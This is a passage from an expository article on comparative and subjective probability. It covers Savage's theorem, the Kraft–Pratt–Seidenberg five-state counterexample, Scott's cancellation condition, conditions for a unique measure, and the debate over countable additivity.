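The interval has width 3/n, compared with 1/n for an exactly equiprobable partition, so it also narrows to a single number as n grows. Savage also showed that for incompatible B and C, the count for B∪C differs from the sum of the counts for B and C by at most 2. Divided by n, this difference is at most 2/n, which tends to zero as n grows, so the probabilities add. As in de Finetti's derivation, the numbers are additive because of the additivity postulate, and the partitions make them unique.

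P6 implies that equiprobable partitions of every size exist, so it is logically stronger than de Finetti's assumption. This extra strength makes the measure agree fully with the ordering. P6 excludes Wakker's ordering by length with its tie-break for the left half of the line, and a similar example of Savage's own. In Wakker's ordering, the left half ranks strictly above the right, but adding any piece of the left half to the right, however short, reverses the ranking, so no partition is fine enough to satisfy P6.

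P6 also requires infinitely many states. If a single state s ranked above the impossible event, P6 would give a partition in which every part ranks below {s}. But one part contains s and so must rank at least as high as {s}. Every single state is therefore null. With only finitely many states, the certain event would be a finite union of null events and so would itself be null, which P5 rules out.

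The same argument shows that P6 contradicts de Finetti's second postulate whenever single states count as events, because that postulate ranks every state above the impossible event. Savage's theory therefore needs his weaker condition on the impossible event. Koopman's view also conflicts with P6, and Savage illustrated the disagreement with a marksman firing at a wall. An ideal point on the bullet could logically strike an ideal line on the wall, so Koopman would call this more probable than the bullet striking nowhere, even though both have numerical probability 0. Koopman's measure therefore only almost agrees with his ordering, although Regoli credits him with one that agrees.

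Savage did not think a person would distinctly prefer to stake a gain on the line. If one replaces the point with a small dot and the line with a narrow band, both have positive probability and the disagreement disappears. He regarded the choice between the two idealizations as a matter of taste.

Savage's theory also allows conditional comparisons, but only when both events have the same condition. It defines B ≽ C given D as B∩D ≽ C∩D. Koopman's comparison of Alba in the rain with Berta in dry weather is therefore not possible in Savage's theory, and his ordering cannot express stochastic independence, which he thought "surprising and unfortunate". Once the measure exists, however, P(B∩D)/P(D) gives the probability of B given D for any D that is not null, and these probabilities determine which events are stochastically independent.

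### From probabilities to utilities

Unlike Ramsey, Savage derived probabilities before utilities. He could then obtain utilities from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries with known probabilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker have since found a more direct derivation.

Under P6, every event has a part with any desired fraction of its probability. A person can therefore find an act that gives any finite list of consequences with any probabilities that sum to 1. Savage shows that she is indifferent between two acts if each consequence has the same probability under both, so she can treat each act as a lottery. P2 then implies von Neumann and Morgenstern's central assumption, that combining two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change which of the two is better.

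Suppose a person assigns utility 1 to a bicycle and 0 to no prize. If she is indifferent between a radio for certain and a bicycle with probability 0.6, the radio has utility 0.6. Suppose an act then gives her the radio with probability 0.5, the bicycle with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.3.

1. The event on which she receives the radio has a part with six-tenths of its probability, which is 0.3.
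2. She exchanges the radio for a bicycle on that part and for nothing on the rest of the event. Since she was indifferent between the radio and a 0.6 chance of a bicycle, and the acts agree everywhere else, she is indifferent to the exchange.
3. She now receives a bicycle with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

The original act is therefore as good as a 0.5 chance of a bicycle. Weighting the utilities by their probabilities gives the same number: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5.

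In general, let f give x₁ on E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to xₙ on Eₙ. Its subjective expected utility is

SEU(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ).

Savage's theorem states that if a person's preferences satisfy P1 to P6, there are a finitely additive probability P and a utility function u such that, for any acts f and g with finitely many consequences,

f ≽ g if and only if SEU(f) ≥ SEU(g).

There is only one such P. The utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit. If u represents the preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences, with a utility function that is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

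Savage knew of no argument that it is unreasonable to violate countable additivity, the sum rule for infinite sequences of events, and he left it out of his postulates. Stinchcombe shows that this has odd consequences. Suppose a positive whole number is chosen, with none favoured over another, and an act pays 1/n euros if the number is n. The act always pays something, but for any positive amount, it pays more than that amount for only finitely many numbers. Together those numbers have probability 0, so the expected payoff is 0. A person who values money in proportion to its amount is therefore indifferent between this act and receiving nothing.

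Stinchcombe also describes an example by Ernest Adams in which such a person accepts a sure loss. A positive whole number is drawn, with probability 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2 and so on, halving each time. These probabilities sum to only 1/2, which finite additivity allows. For each number n, someone offers her a bet that pays her the probability of n in euros, whatever happens, and costs her 90 cents if n is drawn. Each bet is favourable, because its expected cost is nine-tenths of the payment. If she accepts them all, she receives a total of 50 cents and loses 90, whichever number is drawn. De Finetti's proof that coherent prices are safe from a sure loss does not cover this case, because it concerns only finitely many bets.

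The theorem also does not cover finite sets of states, such as the race without a coin or a lottery, because P6 fails there. De Finetti had stressed the question of whether every finite ordering that satisfies the conditions on events has an agreeing measure, and in 1954 Savage still called it open.

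## The finite case and the counterexample of 1959

Neither de Finetti's derivation nor Savage's covers a finite set of states such as the race, so it took separate work to find out whether de Finetti's four postulates guarantee an agreeing measure for such a set.

De Finetti took up the finite case in 1949, in a reply to the mathematician George Pólya, who thought that numbers should play little part in describing beliefs. Snow (2005) recounts in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* that de Finetti left out the lotteries this time. He considered only the 2ⁿ events that n states can form and translated each comparison into an inequality. For example, if "Alba or Berta" ranks above "Carla", the probabilities must satisfy P(Alba) + P(Berta) > P(Carla). A measure agrees with the ordering when it satisfies all the inequalities and the equations for ties.

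According to Snow, de Finetti conjectured that his postulates always make this possible. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, write only that he asked in 1931 whether they do. Snow's date is more plausible, because the 1931 derivation relies on lotteries of every size.

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that every ordering that satisfies the postulates has an agreeing measure when there are at most four states, but that some orderings have none when there are five or more. The case of three runners is easy to check. Once a person has ranked the runners, the only comparison left is between the favourite and the other two together, and for each answer the postulates allow, some probabilities fit.

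### Five runners

Suppose five runners wear the numbers 1 to 5 and exactly one of them will win. Write {1,3} for the event that runner 1 or runner 3 wins, and ≺ for "strictly less probable than". van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, present the counterexample as four comparisons, which in this notation are:

- {4} ≺ {1,3}
- {2,3} ≺ {1,4}
- {1,5} ≺ {3,4}
- {1,3,4} ≺ {2,5}

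If a measure agreed with them, the runners' probabilities p₁, …, p₅ would satisfy four inequalities:

- p₄ < p₁ + p₃
- p₂ + p₃ < p₁ + p₄
- p₁ + p₅ < p₃ + p₄
- p₁ + p₃ + p₄ < p₂ + p₅

Runners 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and runners 2 and 5 appear once on each side. Adding the inequalities therefore gives

2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅ < 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅,

which is impossible.

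Adding the first two inequalities gives p₂ < 2p₁, so runner 2 must be less than twice as likely to win as runner 1. Adding the last two gives p₂ > 2p₁, which contradicts this.

This conflict cannot be derived from the additivity postulate, because the postulate compares events and no event contains runner 1 twice. De Finetti's rule (4′) allows two comparisons to be added only if the two events on the left are incompatible with each other and the two on the right are too. No two of the four comparisons meet this condition. For example, the first and second both have runner 1 on the right. The person also cannot simplify any of the comparisons by removing a shared runner, since none has the same runner on both sides.

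The four comparisons might conflict with some further comparison, so we must still show that they fit into a complete ordering that satisfies the postulates. To construct one, we give runners 1 to 5 scores of 5, 10, 1, 6 and 2 points, and score each event by adding its runners' points. Among the 32 events, nine pairs have equal scores, and no three events have the same score. We rank the events by score and break the nine ties as follows.

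| Score | Lower event | Higher event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | {4} | {1,3} |
| 7 | {1,5} | {3,4} |
| 8 | {4,5} | {1,3,5} |
| 11 | {2,3} | {1,4} |
| 12 | {1,3,4} | {2,5} |
| 13 | {2,3,5} | {1,4,5} |
| 16 | {2,4} | {1,2,3} |
| 17 | {1,2,5} | {2,3,4} |
| 18 | {2,4,5} | {1,2,3,5} |

This ordering puts all 32 events in a single line, so it is complete and transitive. The impossible event scores 0, the certain event scores 24, and all others lie strictly between them. The ordering also satisfies the additivity postulate. Adding the same runners to two events does not change the difference between their scores, so an event with the higher score keeps it. If the scores were equal, they stay equal, and the table ranks the new pair in the same order as the old one. For example, {4} is below {1,3} in the table, and it stays below when runner 2, runner 5 or both are added to each event.

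All four postulates therefore hold, and the ordering contains the four contradictory comparisons. Dividing the scores by 24 gives a measure that almost agrees with the ordering. They differ only on the nine tie-breaks, where the measure gives equal probabilities to events that the ordering ranks one above the other.

### What a coin would reveal

Kraft and his colleagues also found that adding events could make de Finetti's claim hold. Suppose someone tosses a coin on the day of the race. For each runner, the person ranking the events thinks "heads, and this runner wins" exactly as probable as "tails, and this runner wins". These two events are called H1 and T1 for runner 1, and so on. Requiring her enlarged ordering to satisfy the postulates reveals the contradiction.

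1. From {4} ≺ {1,3} it follows that H4 ≺ H1∪H3. Otherwise T4 would also rank at least as high as T1∪T3, and adding the heads and tails comparisons would put {4} at least as high as {1,3}.
2. From {2,3} ≺ {1,4} it follows in the same way that T2∪T3 ≺ T1∪T4.
3. These two comparisons have no events in common on either side, so rule (4′) applies and gives H4∪T2∪T3 ≺ H1∪H3∪T1∪T4.
4. H4 ties with T4 and T3 ties with H3, so they cancel. What remains is T2 ≺ H1∪T1, which means that "runner 2 wins and the coin lands tails" is less probable than "runner 1 wins".

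The other two comparisons lead to the opposite conclusion. The coin divides runner 2's victory into two halves, and the person can compare one half with runner 1's victory. The additivity postulate then rules out her ordering. Exposing other violations may require more than one toss.

Snow reports that de Finetti knew in 1949 that extra events could save his conjecture if necessary, but did not pursue the idea. Snow suspects that de Finetti valued the conjecture partly because it involved no gambling equipment, and doubts that a coin can belong to a purely subjective foundation. But the person only has to consider the coin's two sides equally probable whoever wins, even if the coin is not objectively fair. If she can imagine such a coin, she has a reason to revise at least one of her four comparisons.

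### Scott's cancellation condition

Without extra events, the ordering itself must satisfy a stronger condition. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found one that is sufficient, and in 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave it a simpler form. Take two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, in which events may occur more than once. Suppose that each state belongs to as many events on the first list as on the second. The cancellation condition is then:

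if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i, then Aᵢ ∼ Bᵢ for every i.

The condition must hold for lists of every length m. In the five-runner example, the first list contains the more probable event from each of the four comparisons, and the second contains the less probable one. Each runner appears equally often on both lists, so the condition requires every comparison to be a tie, but all four are strict.

In van Eijck and Renne's statement of Scott's theorem, an ordering of the events of a finite set has an agreeing measure exactly when it is complete, ranks no event below the impossible one, ranks the certain event strictly above the impossible one, and satisfies the cancellation condition. De Finetti's stricter second postulate adds only that every state has positive probability.

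Scott's requirements omit transitivity and the additivity postulate because both follow from the cancellation condition. Suppose that C is incompatible with A and B, and that A ≽ B but B∪C ≻ A∪C. The lists A, B∪C and B, A∪C contain each state equally often, so the condition makes both comparisons ties, which contradicts B∪C ≻ A∪C. The converse half of the postulate follows in the same way, and transitivity follows from the lists A, B, C and B, C, A.

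Conder and Slinko report that Peter Fishburn showed that de Finetti's postulates imply the condition for two or three different comparisons. The condition therefore adds to the postulates only when there are at least four comparisons, the number in the example.

An agreeing measure can exist only if the ordering satisfies the cancellation condition. If P agrees with the ordering, then P(Aᵢ) ≥ P(Bᵢ) for every i. Each state appears equally often in both lists, so the probabilities on the two lists have the same total. None of the inequalities can therefore be strict, and all the comparisons are ties.

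The proof that the condition is sufficient uses geometry. Represent each comparison A ≽ B by a row of n numbers, one for each state. A state that belongs only to A gets 1, a state that belongs only to B gets −1, and any other state gets 0. The four comparisons of the example become:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} ≻ {4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| {1,4} ≻ {2,3} | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
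| {3,4} ≻ {1,5} | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| {2,5} ≻ {1,3,4} | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the states have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, multiplying each number in a row by the probability of its state and adding the products gives P(A) − P(B). An agreeing measure must make this sum positive for every strict comparison and zero for every tie. Each row is also a point in n-dimensional space, and the points where the sum is zero form a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in three dimensions. An agreeing measure therefore corresponds to a hyperplane through the origin that contains all the ties and has all the strict comparisons on one side.

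1. Let K be the set of all weighted averages of the strict points, and let L be the set of all points that one can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting multiples of the ties. If there are no ties, L is just the origin.
2. If K and L have no point in common, the separating hyperplane theorem supplies a hyperplane that contains L and leaves K strictly on one side.
3. If K and L do have a point in common, some positive multiples of strict rows, together with some multiples of ties, add up to a row of zeros. Since every entry is a whole number, one can choose whole numbers for the multiples too. Where a tie has a negative multiple, reverse the tie.
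4. Now write down each comparison as often as its multiple indicates. Each state appears equally often on both sides, and at least one comparison is strict. The cancellation condition forbids this, so K and L have no common point and the hyperplane exists.
5. The hyperplane gives one number for each state. None of the numbers is negative, because no state ranks below the impossible event. Their sum is positive, because the certain event ranks above the impossible one. Dividing each number by the sum gives the probabilities.

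In the example, the four strict rows sum to zero, so the origin lies in K and no hyperplane can separate K from L.

### Whether the condition is as compelling as additivity

Scott gave no argument that a reasonable person should count how often each state occurs in a list of comparisons. Snow gives such an argument, but first questions whether rationality alone could require an ordering to have an agreeing measure.

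Suppose runners 1 to 5 have probabilities of 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31, respectively. One person ranks events by probability, and another ranks each event by its likeliest runner alone. The second person violates the additivity postulate because she considers "runner 4 or 5" no more probable than "runner 5". Yet each can work out the other's ranking. For instance, the second person can find the more probable of two events by removing the runners they share and looking for the likeliest of those that remain. Snow concludes that if one ranking is reasonable, so is the other, and that one must say what a ranking is for before calling it defective.

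He therefore sets a task in which a person receives several pairs of events and chooses one event from each pair, aiming for as many of her chosen events as possible to occur. In the example, she chooses {1,3}, {1,4}, {3,4} and {2,5}, and expects more of these to occur than of the four she rejects. But this cannot happen, because two chosen and two rejected events occur if runner 1, 3 or 4 wins, and one of each occurs if runner 2 or 5 wins.

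She can lose money by acting on these comparisons. Suppose she holds a ticket on the less probable event in each of the four comparisons, and each winning ticket pays one euro. If she pays a cent to exchange each ticket for one on the more probable event, the four new tickets pay exactly as much in total as the old ones, whoever wins, and she has lost four cents.

Snow calls this predicament less dramatic than a Dutch book, and Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, makes the difference precise. Someone who thinks B more probable than A should accept a gamble that pays her 1 if B occurs without A and costs her 1 if A occurs without B. In the example, the four gambles she finds attractive add up to zero in every state, which Slinko calls a neutral portfolio. She loses money on it only if she pays to acquire it. A sure loss, where the gambles themselves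 lose her money in every state, is possible only if no measure even almost agrees with her ordering, which requires at least six states.

All these arguments, like the argument that someone who violates the additivity postulate can lose money, assume that the person judges each exchange or gamble without regard to the others. But the additivity postulate has a second defence. A person considering a single choice can see that a runner on both tickets gives her no reason to prefer either. The cancellation condition has no such defence in the example, because the two events in each pair share no runner. She can discover the problem only by considering four choices together and counting. The condition is therefore less obvious than the additivity postulate, though anyone who values bets one at a time is committed to both.

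Snow also suggests a defence without bets, which asks a person to compare differences in probability. If "runner 1 or 3" ranks above runner 4, then runner 1's chance is larger than the lead of runner 4 over runner 3. Treating the other comparisons in the same way gives a chain:

1. Runner 1's chance exceeds the lead of runner 4 over runner 3.
2. That lead exceeds the lead of runner 2 over runner 1.
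3. That lead exceeds the lead of "runner 3 or 4" over runner 5.
4. That lead exceeds runner 1's chance.

Runner 1's chance would then exceed itself, so a transitive ranking of differences excludes the counterexample. Snow adds one assumption about collections of events and proves that an agreeing measure then always exists. His approach explains well what is wrong with the four comparisons, but it assumes more than de Finetti did, since de Finetti's postulates require no judgments about differences.

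### How many orderings have no agreeing measure

Conder and Slinko counted the orderings by computer. They left out orderings with ties and treated two orderings as the same if they differed only in the numbering of the states. The count took less than a minute for five states and twelve hours for six.

| Orderings that satisfy de Finetti's postulates | Five states | Six states |
|---|---|---|
| with an agreeing measure | 516 | 124,187 |
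| with only an almost agreeing measure | 30 | 40,055 |
| with neither | 0 | 5,202 |
| total | 546 | 169,444 |

The share of orderings without an agreeing measure rises from about 5 per cent to about 27 per cent, so the counterexample is not an isolated case. These figures do not measure how often people hold such opinions, because there is no reason to think that every ordering is equally common.

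The count for five states also settled whether every five-state ordering has at least an almost agreeing measure, which Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg had left open. They had constructed the first six-state ordering that has none. The 5,202 six-state orderings without such a measure are the ones that expose a person to a sure loss.

### How many comparisons one must check

Scott's condition covers lists of every length, but for a given number of states, we don't need to check them all. Fishburn defined f(n) as the smallest number k such that every ordering of n states with no agreeing measure has a violation of the cancellation condition involving at most k different comparisons, each of which may be repeated.

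The value of f(n) is 4 for five states and 5 for six. Of the 45,257 six-state orderings without an agreeing measure, all but 270 have a violation with four comparisons, and those 270 have one with five. The work of Kraft and his colleagues implies that f(n) is never more than n + 1. Fishburn proved that it is at least n − 1 for five or more states, and conjectured that it is always exactly n − 1.

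Conder and Slinko refuted this with seven states. They gave the states scores of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11 and, as in the ordering of the five runners, broke the ties between events with equal scores. The resulting ordering satisfies de Finetti's postulates and contains seven comparisons:

- {2,3} ≻ {1,4}
- {1,5} ≻ {3,4}
- {1,3} ≻ {2,6,7}
- {4,5,7} ≻ {1,2}
- {2,4,6} ≻ {1,3,7}
- {1,3,6} ≻ {2,4,5}
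- {2,4,7} ≻ {3,5,6}

States 1 to 4 each appear three times on each side, and states 5 to 7 each appear twice. The seven comparisons together are therefore contradictory, but the ordering contains no contradiction with six or fewer comparisons. So f(7) is at least 7, whereas Fishburn conjectured that it was 6. In another of their seven-state orderings, the shortest contradiction uses seven different comparisons, one of them twice.

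Conder and Slinko proposed instead that f(n) = n for seven or more states. According to Slinko, Conder later showed that f(n) is at least n for every number of states from 7 to 13, and Marshall showed the same for many prime numbers above 131. In 2008 it was still unknown whether f(7) is 7 or 8.

Fishburn's lower bound alone shows that no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every finite set. Ibeling and colleagues use it to prove that a logic whose only statements about probability are comparisons of two events has no finite list of axioms. If the logic can also express sums of probabilities, a short list is enough. The person in the example needed such a sum to say that runner 2 is more than twice as likely to win as runner 1.

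*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) extends this line of research. It gives the exact conditions under which a single measure fits two separate lists of judgments, one using "more probable than" and the other "at least as probable as". This is useful when a person judges A at least as probable as B but has not decided whether it is strictly more probable. The paper also gives a method for finding axioms for statements of the form "A is at least k times as likely as B".

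### Finite orderings with exactly one measure

The cancellation condition guarantees an agreeing measure but not a unique one. For example, the three-runner ordering that allows Alba's probability to be either 0.40 or 0.45 satisfies the condition. Suppes observed in his 1986 *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability* that one can write down uniqueness conditions for any given finite ordering, but that there seemed to be no very interesting general results.

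Suppes's own subdivision axiom requires that whenever A ≽ B, some event C makes B∪C tie with A. This axiom guarantees that a probability measure exists and is unique. Together with de Finetti's postulates, it also makes all states of a finite set equally probable. To see why, suppose that state s ranked above state t. Let A contain every state except t, and let B contain every state except s. By the additivity postulate, A ranks above B, so the axiom requires an event C such that B∪C ties with A. If C does not contain s, then B∪C is still B, which ranks below A. If C does contain s, then B∪C is the certain event, which ranks above A. No such C exists, so no state can rank above another.

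The axiom thus removes the problem of existence by excluding every race with a favourite.

Uniqueness does not require equal probabilities. Suppose four runners have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A person with these probabilities judges three pairs of incompatible events equally probable:

- runner 1, and "runner 2 or 4"
- runner 2, and "runner 3 or 4"
- "runner 1 or 4", and "runner 2 or 3"

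The first two ties give p₁ = p₂ + p₄ and p₂ = p₃ + p₄. Substituting these into the third, p₁ + p₄ = p₂ + p₃, gives p₃ = 2p₄. Then p₂ = 3p₄ and p₁ = 4p₄, and since the probabilities sum to 1, p₄ is 0.1. The ordering determines all four probabilities even though no two runners are equally likely to win.

Fishburn and Andrew Odlyzko studied such measures in *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989). With three states of positive probability, there are only two, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), ignoring the order of the states. But they found that the number grows rapidly as states are added, and that even a modest number of states allows an "amazing number and variety" of measures.

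*Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) discusses three sets of axioms that guarantee a unique probability measure and extend a sufficient condition by the psychologist Duncan Luce to further cases. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability*, Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021) derived a unique measure on finite sets from judgments that two events are exchangeable, meaning that the person does not mind swapping the events' consequences.

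In the example of the four runners, uniqueness depends on the ties being exact. If the person comes to think runner 1 very slightly more probable than "runner 2 or 4", and otherwise changes only what the postulates then force her to change, the remaining ties no longer determine the probabilities. Few people could say with confidence that two such events are exactly equally probable, so these results apply more readily to dice and lotteries than to races.

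In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for existence of a unique measure* (1976), Suppes and Mario Zanotti avoided the need for ties by also letting a person compare sums of events, such as "two prizes if runner 1 wins" against "one prize if runner 2 wins". The additivity postulate then no longer needs its restriction to incompatible events, because an event can count twice. As Suppes describes the theorem, an ordering of events has an agreeing measure exactly when one can extend it to such sums in accordance with a few simple axioms, including an Archimedean one. Each extension determines a single measure. The three-runner ordering has many extensions, one for each measure that agrees with it, so the choice between 0.40 and 0.45 for Alba depends on how the person compares sums.

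## What must be added to obtain exactly one measure, 1964 to the present

De Finetti and Savage each obtained a single measure by assuming that a person can divide the possibilities into many equally or nearly equally probable parts. Later authors looked for other assumptions that would also give a single measure. Some placed conditions on the events and their ordering, while others added a second experiment, such as spinning a pointer, that the person considers unrelated to the original events.

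### Continuity and divisible events

Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, added two conditions to de Finetti's postulates. Like Savage, he let a possible event be null, meaning it ranks equal to the impossible event. He took no side on whether probability is objective or subjective, since his axioms suit both.

One condition is that there are no atoms, which are non-null events that cannot be split into two non-null parts. The other is monotone continuity. If each event in a sequence A₁, A₂, … contains the one before it, and none ranks above an event B, then their union does not rank above B either. Taking complements shows that if the events instead shrink, and each ranks at least as high as B, then so does their intersection.

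Monotone continuity excludes Wakker's ordering, which ranks by length and breaks ties in favor of the left half of the line. The intervals from 0 to 0.49, from 0 to 0.499 and so on are all shorter than the right half, so they rank below it. But their union is the left half, which ranks above the right half because of the tie-break.

With both conditions, exactly one measure agrees with the ordering. The proof can follow Savage's, with continuity in place of his P6.

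1. Divide the certain event into two non-null parts, set the more probable part aside, divide the other, and so on. The part that is left eventually ranks below any given non-null event B. Otherwise every part set aside would rank at least as high as B. The union of all the parts set aside from the nth division onwards would do so too, but these unions shrink to the impossible event as n grows, so continuity would rank the impossible event as high as B.
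2. Any event has two equally probable halves. One divides it as Savage did, and continuity carries the comparisons over to the limit, where neither half ranks above the other.
3. Repeated halving gives 2, 4, 8 and more equally probable cells, which serve as a scale in the same way as de Finetti's lotteries. The additivity postulate makes the resulting numbers additive.
4. Suppose A ≻ B. If adding an ever smaller event to B always made it at least as probable as A, continuity would make B itself at least as probable as A. Some small non-null event therefore fits into the gap, so P(A) is larger than P(B).

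The measure is also countably additive. If P(A) were larger than the limit of P(Aₙ) for an increasing sequence of events A₁, A₂, … with union A, some event B would have a probability between the two. B would then rank at least as high as every Aₙ but below A, which contradicts continuity.

Villegas assumed that the union of any infinite sequence of events is an event. Regoli reports a remark by Alain Chateauneuf and Jean-Yves Jaffray that an ordinary algebra is enough, but with her definitions uniqueness can then fail. Suppose a person thinks a pointer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping exactly at 12 and is otherwise equally likely to stop anywhere on the dial. Suppose also that the events are finite unions of arcs that include their starting point but not their end point, so that "exactly at 12" is not an event. Every arc then divides into two non-null arcs, and the ordering satisfies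 monotone continuity. Any event that includes 12 ranks above any event that does not, and otherwise the longer event ranks higher. But the ordering would be the same if the chance of stopping at 12 were 80 per cent. Once infinite unions are allowed, "exactly at 12" becomes an event and is an atom, which Villegas's conditions exclude.

Niiniluoto, in *A Note on Fine and Tight Qualitative Probabilities*, strengthened Villegas's theorem and corrected a flaw in Savage's proof. He studied "fine" orderings, in which every non-null event B has a finite partition whose cells all rank no higher than B. Such an ordering either has no atoms or consists entirely of n equally probable atoms, like a fair die. Atoms cannot have unequal probabilities, because in any partition the cell containing the more probable atom would rank above the less probable one.

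Villegas's theorem requires infinitely many states, and any single state that counts as an event must be null. It therefore conflicts with de Finetti's second postulate, as Savage's theory does. De Finetti would have objected even more strongly to monotone continuity, because he denied that rational belief must be countably additive.

### The dispute over countable additivity

Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, dates de Finetti's adoption of this view to the second half of 1929. De Finetti defended it in 1930 in open letters exchanged with the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and his 1931 account of coherence gave it a foundation. Coherence rules out sure losses only from finitely many bets, so it does not require countable additivity. Regazzini adds that extending the argument to infinitely many bets would first require extra rules to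 define the total gain.

De Finetti's standard example is a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. In an ordinary lottery that gives the numbers from 1 to n equal chances, the probability of any single number approaches 0 as n grows, and the probability of an even number approaches 1/2. These limits are coherent, and de Finetti proved that coherent probabilities can always be extended to further events, so every set of numbers can have a probability. The lottery over all the whole numbers violates monotone continuity because the events {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on all have probability 0, but their union is certain.

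Under countable additivity, by contrast, some finite set of numbers must have a probability of at least 0.99, which leaves at most 0.01 for the infinitely many others. De Finetti thought it bizarre that a rule of logic should force such an opinion on anyone.

Fréchet proposed to keep countable additivity by giving some events no probability, just as some sets have no length in measure theory. De Finetti replied that this would not help. If the fair lottery draws one of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the interval from 1/(n+1) to 1/n, including only its upper end, has probability 0 for every n, although together these intervals cover every possibility. Countable additivity therefore fails even for intervals, which were Fréchet's own typical example of events that do have a probability.

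Fréchet also argued from frequencies. In any number of draws, the frequencies of the numbers drawn sum to 1, so he thought the probabilities they estimate must also sum to 1. De Finetti answered that someone who draws repeatedly from a fair infinite lottery should expect never to see the same number twice. After n draws, n different numbers would each have frequency 1/n, which would fall towards 0 as the draws continue.

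De Finetti knew that giving up countable additivity has unwelcome consequences. In one of his examples, a coin lands tails on every toss after a certain point, but the person gives probability 0 to each particular toss being that point. The probabilities for any finite number of tosses are then the same as for a fair coin, but the share of heads is certain to approach 0 in the long run instead of 1/2. De Finetti also had to weaken a theorem of his own about random paths. He wrote that he would be happy to find a reasonable argument for countable additivity.

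Bingham (2010), in *Finite Additivity versus Countable Additivity*, defends countable additivity on practical grounds. To find the probability that the number of calls to an exchange is odd, for example, a mathematician adds the probabilities of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and Bingham is not prepared to give up that freedom. But mathematicians have also proved serious results using finite additivity. Savage and Lester Dubins used it to prove that a gambler in an unfair casino who needs to reach a fixed sum does best to bet boldly. Paul-André Meyer and his student Traki found a countably additive proof only in 1971.

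Under finite additivity, an infinite lottery can also be fair in more than one sense. Fairness could require that each remainder on division by any positive integer m have probability 1/m, that adding one to every number in a set leave the set's probability unchanged, or that probabilities equal limiting frequencies wherever these exist. Bingham reports a proof that each requirement is strictly stronger than the one before. So judging that no number is favoured does not determine a single measure.

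The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Mark Schervish challenged de Finetti and Savage on their own ground. Seidenfeld and Schervish (1983), in *A Conflict between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book*, show that three claims cannot all be true:

- Betting arguments fix the standard of coherent belief.
- Finitely additive probability is coherent.
- A rational person's preferences need not include any prize that has the same value whatever happens.

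The betting argument gives a definite verdict only if some prize counts as constant. Consider the act that pays 1/n euros if the fair lottery draws n, which has an expected value of 0. A person who gives it away for nothing loses something whichever number comes up. Under the criterion that Regazzini states, this is not a sure loss, because her loss can be smaller than any fixed positive amount. But if we measure her losses in vouchers, each worth 1/n euros if n is drawn, she loses exactly one voucher in every case, which is a sure loss.

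A follower of Savage can avoid this problem by giving up the third claim, since Savage's postulates already refer to acts that give the same consequence in every state. Finite additivity then remains coherent, but the theory requires more of preferences than originally stated.

### Allowing indivisible events

Villegas's theorem does not apply to a pointer that may stick at 12. In 2019 the economist Andrew Mackenzie extended it to such cases in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, which keeps monotone continuity and uses no cancellation condition. In the simplest version, each atom contains a single state, called its core, that carries all of the atom's probability. Exactly one countably additive measure agrees with the ordering if the set of all the cores is no more probable than its complement.

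The complement contains no atoms, so it can serve as a scale. Because it is at least as probable as all the cores together, every combination of cores ties with some part of it. Suppose the pointer has a 40 per cent chance of stopping exactly at 12. The rest of the dial has 60 per cent, so "exactly at 12" ties with two-thirds of the rest, and only a probability of 40 per cent fits this tie. If the chance of stopping at 12 is 90 per cent, nothing on the rest of the dial ties with it, and the ordering is the same as it would be at 80 per cent.

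Mackenzie's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Regoli describes a result that she and Giulianella Coletti published in 1986, in which a person can measure atoms step by step. Suppose a pointer stops exactly at 12, 4 or 8 with probabilities 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35 respectively, and otherwise stops anywhere else on the dial. The atoms' probabilities total 0.80, which violates Mackenzie's condition. But stopping at 12 is as likely as stopping in three-quarters of the rest of the dial. Stopping at 4 is as likely as stopping either at 12 or in three-quarters of the rest, and stopping at 8 is as likely as stopping either at 4 or in a quarter of the rest. All the probabilities follow from these ties.

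Both results require some part of the possibilities to be free of atoms, so neither covers a finite race. In 1967, Duncan Luce gave conditions that cover some finite cases as well as infinite ones. He required that the ordering contain enough copies of events, where a copy of C is any event that ties with C. Suppose A and B are incompatible, A ≻ C and B ≽ D. Luce's solvability axiom requires that some event that ties with A∪B contain a copy of C and a copy of D that are incompatible with each other.

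Luce also needed an Archimedean condition. It concerns sequences of events that begin with a non-null event A. Each later event is the union of two incompatible events, one as probable as the previous event in the sequence and the other as probable as A. Luce required every such sequence to be finite. Counting the steps measures another event by how many times A fits into it. The condition excludes events that are infinitely less probable than others but still more probable than the impossible event.

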